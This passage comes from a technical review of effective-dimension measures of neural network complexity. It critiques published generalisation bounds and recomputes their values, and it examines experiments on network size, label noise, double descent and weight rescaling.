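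The assumption also fails for any network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit, including its bias, and halving those coming out leaves the predictions unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore gives the Fisher matrix an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The networks in the 2021 experiments used leaky ReLU units, which have the same property, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them.

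Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the full-rank assumption often fails for classical networks. To get around this, they divide the parameter space into small pieces and replace the model in each piece with a linear approximation whose Fisher matrix they treat as constant. They prove a bound for this approximate model, which they argue is close to the original if the pieces are small enough that the Fisher matrix changes little within each one.

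However, the proof undercounts the boxes. If we cut the range of each parameter into $m$ parts, we get at least $m^d$ pieces. Covering them separately takes at least one box per piece, even if the parameters have no effect on the predictions. The proof instead divides the number of boxes along each direction by roughly $m$, even when the result is a small fraction of a box. The error is harmless in directions that span many boxes, but not in the degenerate directions that the argument is meant to handle. With a correct count, the logarithm of the number of boxes includes a term $d\log m$, so the bound again depends on the parameter count $d$.

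The proofs have another gap, even when the Fisher matrix has full rank. They count boxes by Fisher length, but the step that bounds the change in the loss requires boxes that are small in ordinary length. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a box of Fisher length $r$ has ordinary length $r/\sqrt\lambda$. In the four-parameter model, this is about $16r$ for the weakest direction, so the loss could change by about 16 times as much as the proofs allow.

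This second gap may be fixable, because predictions barely change along weak directions. A complete proof would have to show that the loss also barely changes, both on average and on the training sample. Datres and colleagues take this approach, but they need further assumptions.

### The local bound

The 2021 theorem of Abbas and colleagues covers only a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a parameter setting $\theta^\star$:

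$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{some setting in the ball has a gap of at least }\frac{4M\varepsilon}{\sqrt\kappa}\right)\le c\,(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^d\,\kappa^{d_{n,\gamma,\varepsilon}/2}\exp\left(-\frac{16\pi\log n}{\gamma}\Big(\frac{M\varepsilon}{B}\Big)^2\right).$$

Here $d_{n,\gamma,\varepsilon}$ is the local effective dimension, and $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the logarithm of the Fisher matrix changes. The theorem assumes a bounded loss that changes at a limited rate. An extension in the paper's appendix relaxes the rate condition to include losses such as relative entropy.

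To show that the bound is not vacuous, Abbas and colleagues evaluated it for a network with about 100,000 parameters trained on MNIST. They set $M=B=1$, $\gamma=0.003$ and $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, and used $2\sqrt d\approx632$ for the factor $c\,(1+\varepsilon\Lambda)^d$. For $n=500{,}000$, they report that the logarithm of the bound's right-hand side is $-98{,}507$, which would make a gap above the ceiling practically impossible.

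The formula actually gives about $+34{,}055$ for the logarithm of the bound. For these values, $\kappa$ is 18.2 and its logarithm is 2.90. The local effective dimension is 23,474, so the logarithm of $\kappa^{d_{n,\gamma,\varepsilon}/2}$ is about 34,049. The constant adds 6.4, and the exponential subtracts only 0.4 because $\varepsilon^2$ is 1/500,000. The theorem therefore bounds a probability by $e^{34{,}055}$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

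The other values in the paper's December 2021 version have the same problem:

| Examples | Local effective dimension | Ceiling on the gap | Published logarithm | Recalculated logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 23,474 | 0.00132 | −98,507 | +34,055 |
| 1 million | 25,285 | 0.00068 | −91,345 | +44,795 |
| 2 million | 27,594 | 0.00034 | −79,921 | +57,773 |
| 5 million | 31,106 | 0.00014 | −59,307 | +78,424 |
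| 10 million | 33,933 | 0.00007 | −40,316 | +96,565 |

The formula reproduces all five published values to within 7 if we leave $\varepsilon^2$ out of the exponential and calculate $\kappa$ by multiplying $\gamma n/2$ by $\pi\log n$ instead of dividing by it. A missing pair of brackets in the code would cause the second change, so the published values probably come from a programming error.

A simple example confirms that the published values can't be right. Take a fixed classifier whose loss is 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average loss over ten million random examples has a standard deviation of about 0.00009, so it differs from the expected loss by more than 0.00007 over 40% of the time. If the published values were right, this would essentially never happen. The ceiling in the table falls as $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, but random variation in an average falls only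 as $1/\sqrt n$.

Changing $\gamma$ doesn't help. If $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ and $M=B=1$, the exponential can reduce the logarithm by at most 8, because $\gamma$ must be larger than $2\pi\log n/n$. With the paper's constant and a Fisher matrix that doesn't vary within the ball, the right-hand side is always at least 67. Abbas and colleagues note that the bound becomes vacuous for large $n$ if the radius shrinks as a power of $n$ but more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and a radius of $1/\sqrt n$ shrinks even faster.

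A larger ball gives a more meaningful result. With 500,000 examples, the right-hand side drops below 1 at a radius of about 0.39 instead of 0.0014, if the effective dimension stays the same and the Fisher matrix hardly varies within the ball. The ceiling is then about 0.37, compared with 0.76 if we use the full parameter count instead of the effective dimension. A ceiling of 0.37 is still high, and reaching it requires more than eight times as many examples as the MNIST training set contains.

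### Choosing the centre of the ball by training

A more basic limitation is that the local theorem applies only to a centre $\theta^\star$ chosen before the sample is drawn, whereas trained weights depend on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to trained weights, because training selects them for low loss on that same sample.

The Inception network that memorised random labels had a training error of 0% and a test error of 90%. With the same weights, it gets about 90% of the labels wrong on a new randomly labelled sample, so its generalisation gap there is close to zero, as a bound for fixed weights would predict. On the sample used to train it, the gap is 90 percentage points. The weights, the Fisher matrix and the local effective dimension are the same in both cases, and so is the right-hand side of the theorem. The theorem's guarantee can therefore apply only to the new sample.

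One possible repair is to cover the whole parameter space with balls, apply the theorem to each, and add up the probabilities. The result would then apply to any weights that training might find, but the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Another repair is to find the centre with one set of examples and apply the theorem to a second set. This is valid, but we could instead use the second set as a test set to measure the network's performance directly.

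The global theorem avoids this problem by covering all parameter settings, but these include settings that memorise random labels, so its upper bound on the generalisation gap stays large. The local effective dimension could still correlate with the gap in trained networks, but the local theorem doesn't explain why it would.

### A measure with two scales

Datres and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier theorems, replace the full-rank assumption with a weaker one. They limit how fast the Fisher matrix changes but not how fast its logarithm changes, so zero eigenvalues are allowed. They also assume that the model and the true distribution both give every combination of input and label a probability density above some positive minimum, which lets them bound the change in the loss by Fisher length.

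Their measure uses boxes of a small size $s$ and a second scale set by a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. After simplification, it is

$$d_\zeta(s)=\zeta d+\frac{\log\mathbb{E}_\theta\det\left(I+s^{\zeta-1}\hat F(\theta)^{1/2}\right)}{\log(1/s)}.$$

The first term comes from dividing the parameter space into cubes of side length $s^\zeta$. This takes about $s^{-\zeta d}$ cubes, which contributes $\zeta d$ to the dimension. The second term counts the boxes of size $s$ within the cubes. At $\zeta=0$ there is only one cube, and the measure is essentially the global effective dimension of Abbas and colleagues.

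The theorem requires $\zeta\ge\tfrac23$. To keep the boxes from being longer than their cube, the proof raises every eigenvalue below $s^{2-2\zeta}$ to that value. The proof also requires the Fisher matrix to be roughly constant within each cube. The matrix can change by an amount proportional to $s^\zeta$ across a cube, and for small $s$ this is no larger than the minimum eigenvalue $s^{2-2\zeta}$ only if $\zeta\ge2-2\zeta$.

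As a result, the measure in the theorem is at least two-thirds of the parameter count. For example, if a network has 100,000 parameters and its Fisher matrix has rank 1,000, then as the boxes shrink, its ordinary effective dimension approaches 1,000, while the two-scale measure with $\zeta=\tfrac23$ approaches 67,000.

The theorem itself says that

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{some setting has a gap of at least }Cs_n\right)\le H\,s_n^{-d_\zeta(s_n)}\,n^{-K/\gamma},\qquad s_n=\left(\frac{\log n}{\gamma n}\right)^{3/8},$$

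where $C$, $H$ and $K$ are constants that depend on the model. For the right-hand side to vanish, it is again enough to choose $\gamma$ below a limit that includes a factor of $1/d$. The ceiling also falls more slowly than in the earlier theorem. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. Datres and colleagues say that they can guarantee a non-vacuous bound only in the under-parameterised case, with enough data for the size of the model. They have removed an assumption that over-parameterised networks violate, but the new theorem gives no useful guarantee for such networks either.

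Datres and colleagues set $\zeta=0$ in their experiments, which compare the measure with training loss. They explain that the networks have similar numbers of parameters, so $\zeta d$ would be about the same for each. This is a sensible way to compare networks, but the theorem doesn't cover the quantity they measured.

### The Fisher width bound

*Fisher Width* takes a different approach. Instead of counting boxes, it measures how far a set of parameter settings extends in a random direction, after stretching each direction by the square root of its Fisher eigenvalue. For a set $T$ and a Fisher matrix $G$ at a fixed base point, the Fisher width is

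$$w_G(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{v\in T}\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}g_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,v_i\right],$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of $G$, $v_i$ is the component of $v$ along its eigenvector, and the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a ball of radius $r$, the width is between about 0.8 and 1 times $r\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}G}$. The four-parameter model has a trace of 4, so its width is between $1.6r$ and $2r$. Unlike the Fisher effective dimension, the width doesn't change if we add a useless parameter.

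The paper's main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting in $T$ has a gap of at most

$$\frac{CL\,w_G(T-T)}{\sqrt n}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $T-T$ is the set of differences between pairs of settings, and $C$ is a universal constant. $L$ bounds how much the loss on any single example can change per unit of Fisher length. The theorem also requires the loss to be zero at one reference setting. For other losses, we can subtract the loss at that setting, and the bound then applies to the difference between the generalisation gap at a given setting and the gap at the reference setting.

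For a ball, the paper writes the first term using its effective Fisher dimension, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. The term is proportional to

$$\frac{Lr\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\times\text{effective Fisher dimension}}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The product under the square root is the trace, so the effective Fisher dimension has no separate effect. If the largest eigenvalue doubles while the trace stays the same, the effective Fisher dimension halves, but this expression changes only if $L$ does.

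*Fisher Width* concludes that the bound depends on the Fisher spectrum instead of the number of parameters. For the usual log-probability loss, however, the bound still depends on the parameter count through $L$. $L^2$ must be at least $u^\top G^{-1}u$ for every example, where $u$ is the gradient of the loss at the base point. The average of this quantity over examples drawn from the model is $\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}G)=d$, so $L$ is at least $\sqrt d$ whenever the base point is inside $T$. With 100,000 parameters, $L$ multiplies the first term by at least 316.

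The paper's example shows that this factor can be unnecessary. It uses the log-probability loss with exponential families, a class of models that includes Gaussian and coin-flip distributions. If the data come from the model at the base point, the largest gap in a ball averages about $w_G/\sqrt n$ for large $n$, with no factor of $L$. The Fisher width therefore gives the correct size of the gap here, but the general bound is too high by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ or more.

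The theorem also requires a full-rank Fisher matrix, and a set and base point that are fixed before the sample is drawn. A ball around the trained weights would have the same problem as the local theorem. A ball around the initial weights would be valid, but it would have to be large enough to contain the trained weights.

So far the paper's tests cover logistic, softmax and ridge regression on MNIST, with at most 7,840 parameters and no hidden layers. One result gives reason for caution about using the Fisher width of trained models to predict the generalisation gap. In logistic regression on the digits 0 and 1, with no penalty on large weights, the width of the unit ball was 0.1% of its value for an identity Fisher matrix. With the strongest penalty, it was 29.5%. The unpenalised model becomes very confident, so small changes to its weights barely affect its predictions. By this measure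 it looks much simpler than the penalised model, even though penalties usually reduce overfitting.

### Why no bound can be tight for every network

Better proofs might remove some of these weaknesses, but they can achieve only so much. Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that in the over-parameterised setting, no bound calculated from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true expected loss for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

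The underlying difficulty is that different distributions can produce the same training set. Suppose a network fits its training labels perfectly. The labels of all other inputs might follow the pattern the network has learned, or they might be random, with the training labels matching the pattern by chance. A bound calculated from the training set and the network is the same in both cases, so if it is high enough to be valid for random labels, it is far too high for labels that follow the pattern. Such a chance match is very unlikely, but an over-parameterised network can fit so many different labellings that similar ambiguities arise in more ordinary cases.

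This result applies to the local effective dimension if we calculate it from the training inputs and the trained weights. Gastpar and colleagues also considered bounds that take the learning algorithm into account, such as those based on how much the trained network changes when we replace one training example. They found that if an algorithm learns certain sets of distributions well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on all distributions.

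These results don't rule out a bound that is tight for the networks and datasets people use in practice. The compression bound that Wilson cites is tighter for networks with short descriptions, and it is informative on CIFAR-10 because such networks happen to fit real images and labels well. A useful bound based on effective dimension would need a similar assumption about which networks and data are likely.

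## Experiments comparing effective dimension with test performance

Effective dimension might track the performance of trained networks even though no useful bound guarantees it, and two sets of experiments support this idea. Maddox and colleagues compared MacKay's measure with test loss in 2020, and Abbas and colleagues compared the local effective dimension with test error in 2021. Both teams found that their measure falls as networks get larger and generalise better, but some of this agreement has simpler explanations.

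### Larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Abbas and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers. They varied the number of units in each layer to produce networks with 20,000 to 100,000 parameters for MNIST and 500,000 to 10 million for CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data and repeated every run ten times from different starting weights. They aimed for zero training error so that the test error would equal the generalisation gap.

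At the end of each run, they calculated the normalised local effective dimension using K-FAC, $n=60{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$. On both datasets, it fell along with the test error as the networks grew. The paper plots this as averages over the ten runs and does not give correlation coefficients. It also describes both datasets as having 60,000 training and 20,000 test images, which isn't the standard split for either.

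### The effect of dividing by the number of parameters

The normalised effective dimension is the effective dimension divided by the parameter count $d$, so it can fall just because $d$ grows. Suppose that a network has 1,000 active directions with equal Fisher eigenvalues, and that its other directions have no effect on its predictions. The trace normalisation sets each active eigenvalue to $d/1000$, so the effective dimension is

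$$d_{n,\gamma}=1000\,\frac{\log\left(1+\kappa d/1000\right)}{\log\kappa}.$$

With Abbas and colleagues' settings, $\kappa$ is about 868. The table shows the effect of adding useless parameters across their MNIST range.

| Parameters | Active directions | Effective dimension | Normalised effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,443 | 0.072 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,681 | 0.017 |

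The normalised value falls by 77%, although both networks can make exactly the same predictions. The effective dimension itself rises by 16%.

Something similar seems to have happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment, judging by the published numbers. At this sample size, the effective dimension of the smallest network, which has 500,000 parameters, can exceed 500,000 only slightly, even if all its eigenvalues are equal. Abbas and colleagues report an effective dimension of 2.19 million for the largest network, which has ten million parameters. The effective dimension must therefore have more than quadrupled from the smallest network to the largest, while the test error fell. K-FAC may have caused some of this increase, since it greatly overestimates the effective dimension of the largest network.

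The MNIST results probably follow the same pattern. When Abbas and colleagues evaluated their bound, they reported an effective dimension of up to 33,933 for a network with about 100,000 parameters. The settings were different, but this is well above the roughly 20,000 that their smallest MNIST network could reach.

In the formulas for linear models, the generalisation gap depends on the effective number of parameters divided by the number of examples. There is no similar justification for dividing by the total number of parameters to get the normalised value. That value can still be read as the share of parameters that are active, and a fall in this share as networks grow suggests that larger networks have more redundancy.

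Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same contrast with a different measure. They trained ResNets of various widths on CIFAR-10, then removed the smallest weights until the training loss was about to rise sharply. Wider networks kept more weights, but a smaller fraction of their total. Test error also fell with width, so the fraction remaining, unlike the number, correctly predicted that the wider networks would do better.

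A fraction can therefore be a good predictor when researchers widen a single architecture. But $1/d$ also falls as the network widens, and it requires no training. To show that the normalised effective dimension adds information, an experiment would have to compare it with $1/d$ or compare networks of the same size. The size experiments of Abbas and colleagues make neither comparison.

### Randomised labels at a fixed size

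The second experiment in the 2021 paper avoids this problem by keeping the number of parameters, $d$, constant for each dataset. Abbas and colleagues used about 100,000 parameters for MNIST and ten million for CIFAR-10, and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the training labels with random ones. They trained each network until it fitted every label or had made 600 passes through the data, again with ten runs per setting. Test error and local effective dimension both increased with the share of random labels, and dividing by $d$ doesn't affect this trend.

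The same group, Abbas and colleagues, had run a smaller version of this experiment in 2020 on a network with one hidden layer, six inputs, two outputs and 880 weights. They trained it to zero loss on 1,000 artificial data points that formed clusters, and randomised more of the labels each time. The effective dimension at the trained weights, averaged over ten runs, increased as more labels were randomised. The network had fewer weights than examples, so it was not over-parameterised, and the published graph doesn't show test errors, only the effective dimension.

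These results show that the local effective dimension, unlike the VC dimension and the global effective dimension, can distinguish learning a pattern from memorising noise. They also fit with Bauer and colleagues' experiment, where training on shuffled labels left a more even Fisher spectrum, which means a higher effective dimension.

However, this is an easy test to pass, because anything that rises steadily with label noise would agree with the test error across the five settings. The number of training steps needed to fit the labels might do so, since Zhang and colleagues found that random labels take somewhat longer to fit. The differences in test error are also much larger than those between networks someone might realistically choose from. None of the settings has entirely correct labels, although that is the usual case in practice.

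### Double descent in ResNet18

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data, with a small penalty on large weights and random cropping and flipping of the images. To estimate MacKay's measure, they calculated 100 eigenvalues of the Hessian on the training data with the cropping and flipping turned off.

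As the networks became wider, test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the training loss was close to zero, the effective dimension fell together with the test loss. The test error did not show double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues did find double descent in test error on CIFAR-100, perhaps because they trained for 20 times as long. When Maddox and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels, double descent appeared in the test error too, and the effective dimension again fell during the second descent.

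A hundred eigenvalues may cover little more than the isolated large ones, because a classifier tends to have about as many of these as it has classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. To check their method, Maddox and colleagues trained much smaller networks, for which they could calculate every eigenvalue. These networks had at most about 6,000 parameters and learned to separate two spirals of points from 3,000 examples. They repeated each setting 25 times. Both the test loss and the effective dimension showed double descent as they added layers. When they instead widened a network with three hidden layers, both stayed roughly constant once the training loss had reached zero.

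The ResNet18 result is weaker evidence than it might seem. Test loss falls as width increases during the second descent, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily with width will correlate strongly with test loss.

### Width, depth and rival measures

In a second experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained convolutional networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-100 and compared those with low training loss. Wide, shallow networks had high test loss and high effective dimension, while deeper ones had lower values of both. Effective dimension could therefore distinguish networks with similar numbers of parameters, which $1/d$ can't do.

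The paper compares effective dimension with several other measures:

- **Path norm:** square every weight, feed the network an input of all ones, add up its outputs and take the square root. The result is large if there are many strong paths from the inputs to the outputs.
- **PAC-Bayes flatness:** add random noise to the weights and find the largest standard deviation $\sigma$ that raises the average training error by no more than 0.1. The measure is $1/\sigma^2$, so flatter minima have lower values. The name comes from a family of generalisation bounds for networks with randomly perturbed weights.
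- **Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes flatness:** the same, except that larger weights receive more noise.

The table gives the correlation of each measure with the generalisation gap, for networks with a training loss below 0.1. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Measure | ResNet18, different widths | ResNet18, 20% of labels corrupted | Convolutional networks, different widths and depths |
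|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Path norm | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of path norm | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | −0.86 | 0.78 | −0.89 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Effective dimension does clearly better than the path norm and the two flatness measures, but the logarithm of the path norm does better than effective dimension in two of the three experiments. If we also include the correlations with test loss and test error, the logarithm of the path norm does better in six of the nine comparisons.

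Maddox and colleagues say this result surprised them. They still prefer effective dimension, because it is more clearly connected to the functions a network represents, and because the path norm is very sensitive to which network sizes are included. However, taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the networks, and the ordinary path norm's lower correlation comes from a few small networks with enormous values. For someone who only wants to pick the best network, the path norm may be just as useful as effective dimension.

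The negative correlations for PAC-Bayes flatness have a similar cause to the problem with dividing by $d$. Adding noise of size $\sigma$ to $d$ weights moves the network a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. If the network can tolerate only a fixed distance, 100 times as many parameters makes $\sigma$ one-tenth as large and $1/\sigma^2$ 100 times as large. The measure can therefore increase with network size even when generalisation improves.

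### Why the comparison needs a low training loss

Maddox and colleagues recommend choosing the network with the lower effective dimension only when the networks have the same training error. A network that is too small to fit the data may have a low effective dimension and a small generalisation gap but still perform badly. In their experiments, they kept only networks with a training loss below 0.1.

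Even with this restriction, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian can differ greatly between the networks being compared, because with cross-entropy loss it shrinks as a network becomes more confident. For a two-class classifier that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Networks with training losses of 0.1 and 0.001 would both qualify for the comparison, but these losses correspond to $p$ of about 0.905 and 0.999, so $p(1-p)$ is about 86 times smaller for the second network.

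Wider networks may therefore have a lower effective dimension partly because they fit the training data more confidently. The unpenalised logistic regression in *Fisher Width* looked simple for the same reason. The correlations in the table don't separate this effect from a real reduction in complexity. Comparing networks that stopped training at exactly the same loss could do so.

### The explanation of double descent

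Maddox and colleagues use flat regions to explain double descent. When a network is only just large enough to fit its training data, the fit depends on precise values for many parameters, so the effective dimension is high. In larger networks, flat regions make up more of the parameter settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to end in one. The data then determine fewer parameters, and the network generalises better.

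Two experiments support the idea that flat directions don't matter. In a trained CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 parameters, even large changes to the weights left more than 99% of the classifications the same, on both training and test images, when the changes avoided the 200 directions with the highest curvature. In a smaller network, a step of length 10 along flat directions had no visible effect on the boundary between the classes, while a step of 0.1 along the three sharpest directions moved it substantially.

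They also illustrate the account with a linear model. They drew 200 labels at random and gave the model 20 informative features, each equal to the label plus noise, then added more and more features of pure noise. Test error peaked when there were about as many features as data points, and the paper's graph shows the effective dimension of the Hessian rising and falling with it.

But this can't happen for a fixed $z$. The Hessian of a linear model is $X^\top X$, whose nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the $200\times200$ matrix $XX^\top$. A new feature with values $f$ adds the matrix $ff^\top$ to $XX^\top$, which can't lower any eigenvalue. MacKay's measure therefore can't fall as we add features.

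The effective dimension of the Hessian's inverse falls. The paper's appendix proves that the effective dimensions of the Hessian and its inverse add up to the Hessian's rank if the inverse leaves out zero eigenvalues and its effective dimension uses the constant $1/z$ instead of $z$. The table shows approximate values for 200 data points and $z=1$, assuming for simplicity that the features are independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.

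| Features | Effective dimension of the Hessian | Effective dimension of its inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 186 | 13.7 |
| 400 | 199 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 199.8 | 0.25 |

Only the last column peaks at 200 features, so the published graph probably shows the measure for the inverse, which is also more relevant to test error. With independent features of variance 1, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2\sum 1/\lambda_i$ to the expected squared error on new inputs, where the sum is over the nonzero eigenvalues. At 200 features, some eigenvalues are close to zero, so the fit is very sensitive to noise in the labels. With more features, these eigenvalues grow and the sum falls.

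In this linear model, test error falls because the data determine the weakest directions better, while the Hessian's effective dimension rises slightly. Wilson, a co-author of the original paper, repeated the ResNet18 and linear comparisons in 2025 and attributed the fall in effective dimension to the signal spreading over more parameters, so that the data determine each one less strongly. That may be true of individual weights, but it doesn't lower the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$.

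The account could still be right for neural networks. Their Hessian depends on the trained weights, so it can become flatter as the network grows, but the linear example is not evidence for this. In linear models, the effective number of parameters that Curth and colleagues calculate at new inputs does fall during the second descent. For neural networks, *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower bound on the expected loss that is closely connected to the Hessian's spectrum at the trained weights. The bound shows double descent at the point where the network can just fit its training data. This suggests that the spectrum matters for double descent, but not that MacKay's measure summarises it correctly.

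### Independent tests

Kuhn and colleagues compared MacKay's measure with one of their own on convolutional networks of various widths, trained on CIFAR-100 in a setup that produced double descent. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest fraction of weights one can keep without raising the training loss by more than 10%. Prunability correlated highly with test loss and captured double descent better than the existing measures in their comparison.

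The soft-rank experiments of Shoham and colleagues gave more favourable results for MacKay's measure, although differences in weight decay may explain part of the result. Shoham and colleagues did not test the trace-normalised measure that Abbas and colleagues proposed. In 2021, Abbas and colleagues asked for tests with bigger models, other datasets and other optimisers, but no independent group seems to have repeated even their original experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

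The more recent support is mainly theoretical. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that an effective dimension calculated at the trained weights controls how much a model's predictions change, on average, when we redraw the noise in one training label and refit the model. The inputs stay fixed, as in Moody's earlier analysis, so the result doesn't directly cover predictions for new inputs.

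Other recent papers report strong results for measures with similar names. Yadav studied 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families and found that the effective dimension of their activations strongly predicted accuracy. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) uses each input's 1,000 nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy around it, and finds that this estimate also correlates with generalisation. Neither paper measures how predictions change with the weights, so their findings are not evidence for or against the results of the experiments on the Fisher matrix and the Hessian.

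### A quantum application

Some researchers use the local effective dimension as a substitute for measuring generalisation. In *Neural Quantum Embedding*, a small classical network transforms each input before a quantum circuit encodes it, to make the two classes easier to tell apart. This lowered the local effective dimension in 200 cases, all using a four-qubit model, with ten artificial datasets of 400 examples each and 20 random starting points per dataset.

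The paper takes the lower effective dimension as evidence of better generalisation because Abbas and colleagues had found that the two were correlated. It doesn't report the generalisation gap for these 200 cases, so we can't tell whether the lower effective dimension predicted a smaller gap. The calculation also appears to cover only the quantum circuit's parameters, and not the classical network's 112, which are also trained on the labelled data and could contribute to overfitting.

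In a separate experiment on real quantum computers, the method raised accuracy from 52% to as much as 96% at telling handwritten zeros from ones. But it also substantially reduced the training loss, so the better accuracy on new data could come entirely from a better fit to the training data, without any reduction in the gap between training and test performance.

### Large language models

No published study seems to have tested whether the Fisher or Hessian version of effective dimension predicts the test performance of large language models. The closest result is from Yadav, who tested 15 language models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Qwen, on a set of news articles. A measure of how much the models compress their activations had a correlation of 0.69 with the quality of their representations, compared with 0.07 for model size.

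Calculating the Fisher spectrum of large language models would be difficult. Pretraining also may not be the best test of effective dimension, because a model that sees most of its training text only once has almost no generalisation gap to predict. Fine-tuning would be a better test, since a model may see a small dataset many times.

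## Stress tests and large comparisons of complexity measures

Maddox et al. and Abbas et al. varied only a few things in their experiments, mainly network size and label noise. A measure that tracks test performance under those changes can still fail to do so under others. Researchers look for such failures by changing a network's weights without changing its predictions, and by training thousands of networks with different settings.

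### Changing the weights without changing the predictions

In a ReLU network without biases, we can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next layer by 10 without changing any prediction. Both versions generalise equally well, so a measure that differs between them is partly measuring something irrelevant to generalisation.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling to challenge the idea that flat minima generalise better. They proved that if a minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a nonzero Hessian, the rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue as large as we like. A very sharp minimum can therefore generalise just as well as a flat one.

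Under an older definition, which uses volume instead of the Hessian, a minimum is flat if a large connected region around it has nearly the same loss. Dinh and colleagues proved that this region has infinite volume for essentially every minimum of such a network, so its size can't distinguish good minima from bad ones. For example, suppose the predictions depend only on the product $w_1w_2$, and the loss is nearly constant when this product is between 0.9 and 1.1. The weights that meet this condition form a strip that gets thinner as $w_1$ grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite.

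The same rescaling changes effective dimension. Take the model $f(x)=w_1w_2x+b$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and inputs with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. The gradient of the output is $(w_2x,\,w_1x,\,1)$, so the Fisher matrix is

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2 & w_1w_2 & 0\\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2 & 0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $w_1^2+w_2^2$, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens when we move from $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$ to $(10,0.1)$, which leaves the product, and so every prediction, unchanged. It treats the Fisher matrix as constant over a tiny ball around each setting.

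| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 2 and 1 | 100.01 and 1 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Trace divided by largest eigenvalue | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| MacKay's measure, $z=1$ | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Fisher effective dimension, $n=60{,}000$, $\gamma=1$ | 2.10 | 1.65 |

Only the rank stays the same. The model becomes more complex by MacKay's measure, because the largest eigenvalue now counts as almost a whole parameter instead of two-thirds of one. It becomes simpler by the Fisher effective dimension, because dividing by the much larger trace shrinks the normalised eigenvalue for $b$ from 1 to 0.03.

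The local effective dimension is therefore "scale invariant" only in the sense that multiplying the whole Fisher matrix by a constant doesn't change it.

In defence of these measures, training reaches some equivalent weights more readily than others. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ change at the same rate in this model, so their difference stays constant. To reach $(10,0.1)$, $w_1$ would have to start at almost 10. Weight decay also favours $(1,1)$, where the sum of the squared weights is 2 instead of about 100. Networks trained in the same way may therefore have similar scales, but this argument is weaker for networks with different initialisations, optimisers or learning rates.

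Another response is to correct the measure. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights. In the example, the curvature along $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, and multiplying it by $w_1^2$ gives 1 at both settings. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that a related measure doesn't change when we rescale all the weights into a unit by the same factor and adjust the rest of the network to compensate.

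We could correct effective dimension in a similar way. If we measure changes in $w_1$ and $w_2$ as proportions of their current values, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0 and the Fisher effective dimension is 2.10 at both settings. Neither Abbas and colleagues nor Maddox and colleagues used this correction, so their experiments don't show how well a corrected measure would work.

Even a well-defined measure of flatness may not explain generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that whether flatness implies good generalisation depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases it provably does. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly. Training methods that seek flat minima also generalise badly in some of these cases, but in others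 they still find networks that generalise well, so something other than flatness must be helping.

### How to score a measure

The simplest way to score a complexity measure is to correlate it with generalisation across a collection of trained networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warn that the result depends on how researchers choose the collection. They give two examples of misleading designs, both of which Abbas and colleagues later used: randomising different shares of the labels, and changing only one or two settings, such as width.

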